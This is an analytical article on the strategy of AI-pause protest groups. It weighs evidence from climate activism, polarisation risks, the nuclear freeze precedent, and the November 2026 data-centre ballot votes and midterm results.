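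AI groups have already had one surge in support, when tens of thousands of people signed up after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. PauseAI's largest rally two months later drew 1,000 people, equal to at most 5% of the sign-ups if there were at least 20,000. Signing up takes seconds, and most of the new supporters have not yet become protesters, though they may still write letters or vote on the issue.

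Supporters of protest also expect it to help policy groups. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that Insulate Britain's unpopular blockades had raised the profile of home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. But according to the estimate in the Yale review, the blockades were unlikely to have brought an insulation policy forward.

Whether AI protest produces a radical flank effect depends on which groups count as radical. Compared with a think tank that drafts testing rules, PauseAI makes a radical demand but uses conventional methods. In American experiments, a radical group's demands made little difference to support for moderates, so PauseAI's lawful marches probably neither help nor harm the think tank much. Stop AI's blockades are more likely to have an effect, though the largest climate experiment found no gain for moderates.

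### The case against

The best-known objections come from the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that protesters' mistakes would also damage researchers and policy organisations. Most people know little about AI safety, so a visible protest might be the first they hear of it. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly distinct from them, but thinks this is very unlikely when the same donors may fund both.

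The climate evidence supports part of this argument. Approval of the German climate movement halved around the time of Last Generation's blockades, but most studies found no fall in concern about climate change or in support for climate policy. Being associated with disruption could therefore hurt AI safety groups' reputations without making voters oppose regulation.

Violence is a greater danger than vandalism, especially after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Moderate organisations can respond quickly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips circulated of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The organisation thus distanced itself from the rhetoric, much as the moderates who gained support in the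 Austrian experiment did.

AI safety groups might also lose access to officials and companies because of protest. Climate activists seem to have kept their access to officials fairly well. The British environment secretary, for example, met Extinction Rebellion members soon after their occupation of London. But climate groups rarely need an oil company's cooperation, whereas many AI safety researchers work for AI companies or test their models. The climate record offers little evidence on whether AI companies would retaliate by shutting these researchers out.

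Leicht also fears that paying people to build a movement would make genuine public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thinks the opposition to the ban was influential because lobbyists clearly had not organized it. The surge in September 2026 would be harder to dismiss as a donor's project, since it followed an employee's resignation. But opponents can point out that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder.

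The climate record gives the most support to the worry that opinion will divide along party lines. Britain's Conservative voters turned against a ban on new oil licences once the parties had taken opposite sides, and ministers used Just Stop Oil to attack Labour. Protesters gave politicians a convenient label for the division, though they didn't create it alone. Agreement between Democratic and Republican voters on AI could be just as fragile.

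De Simone wants to avoid the polarisation of American climate politics "at all costs", and PauseAI US tries to appeal to both parties. Some advocates think their colleagues are too afraid of the public. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the idea of the public as a "wild and crazy god one could awaken". She also argues that regulating AI too little is far more dangerous than regulating it too much. Her argument could justify accepting some political risk, but not a tactic that makes regulation less likely.

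### Where the comparison with climate fails

Stopping climate change requires new heating, transport and farming for billions of people, whereas an AI pause would mainly bind a few companies and their chip suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of these chips. Pressure on a small number of firms can be effective, as it was when banks restricted lending to coal companies. Activists cannot easily disrupt chip production themselves, but governments could monitor or restrict it if they agreed on a pause.

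AI companies' employees may be more useful to activists than bystanders are. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the case of Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract that thousands of its staff had opposed, and then published principles ruling out AI for weapons. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, warned colleagues in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril", according to UnHerd (2026). Coxon's resignation seems to have recruited more people than any blockade. Antagonising sympathetic employees could therefore harm an AI group more than annoying oil workers would harm a climate group.

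Time is the biggest constraint on AI pause activists. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from Britain's campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took 20 years from the founding of its main committee to the 1807 ban. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass in two to three years. Britain's net-zero law and Germany's carbon price both came within 13 months of the first protests, but work on climate legislation was already under way in both countries. AI activists who want a quick result need allies who already have a workable draft treaty.

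Leicht doubts that a mass movement can keep up with the technology. A demand to stop at the level of GPT-4 made sense in 2023 but is now obsolete. Supporters may also resent changes to a demand they have campaigned for, and there is no simple measure of progress, like road deaths, to persuade them that a change is necessary. A general demand for a pause avoids some of these problems but leaves the hardest details to negotiators.

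International competition makes a national victory less valuable for AI pause activists than for climate activists. Emissions cuts by Germany alone would still leave somewhat less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but if the United States alone paused AI development, a Chinese company could build the dangerous system instead. PauseAI wants a treaty for this reason, but it has no organised presence in Asia, and the climate research offers little guidance on protest in a country like China.

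*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could still choose a moratorium out of self-interest as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more dangerous. Winning a race is worth little if the winner loses control of the system. This reasoning applies only to leaders who believe that loss of control is likely, and scientists or a serious accident may do more than marches to convince leaders that it is.

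Some advocates prefer the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as a model. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together, and about a million people joined its march in New York in June 1982. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) draws lessons from the movement for controlling AI. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) quotes a conservative critic who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Lovely's article appeared in the left-wing magazine The Nation and Rothman's in the conservative National Review, an early hint of how the parties might divide.

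### Data-centre votes and the midterms

Voters have restricted the AI industry more directly than the pause groups have. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

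Opposition to local data centres had grown quickly beforehand, reaching 61% in the summer, up 12 points since the spring, while broader views of AI had hardly moved, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that opposition in the spring came from both parties, with 57% of Democrats opposing a data centre in their area and Republicans opposing one by 39% to 28%.

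These campaigns against data centres had a specific target and an immediate local harm to oppose, and local voters or councillors could make the decision themselves. In Peculiar, a small city in Missouri, residents began organising against one project in early 2024. That October the council removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* says this effectively killed the project. A rejected developer can try another town, but enough refusals could slow the growth of computing power.

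Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, which both helps and hurts the argument for a broad coalition. Voting to ban a local data centre does not commit anyone to supporting a treaty on superintelligence. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that AI safety needs allies with their own political power. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, fears that such an alliance would overwhelm the safety message, and says the two sides disagree about data centres' water use. Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material.

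The midterm elections on the same day also went badly for the industry. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) had found distrust of large technology companies in both parties. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reported that industry campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so some candidates with pro-safety backing may have won for other reasons. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.
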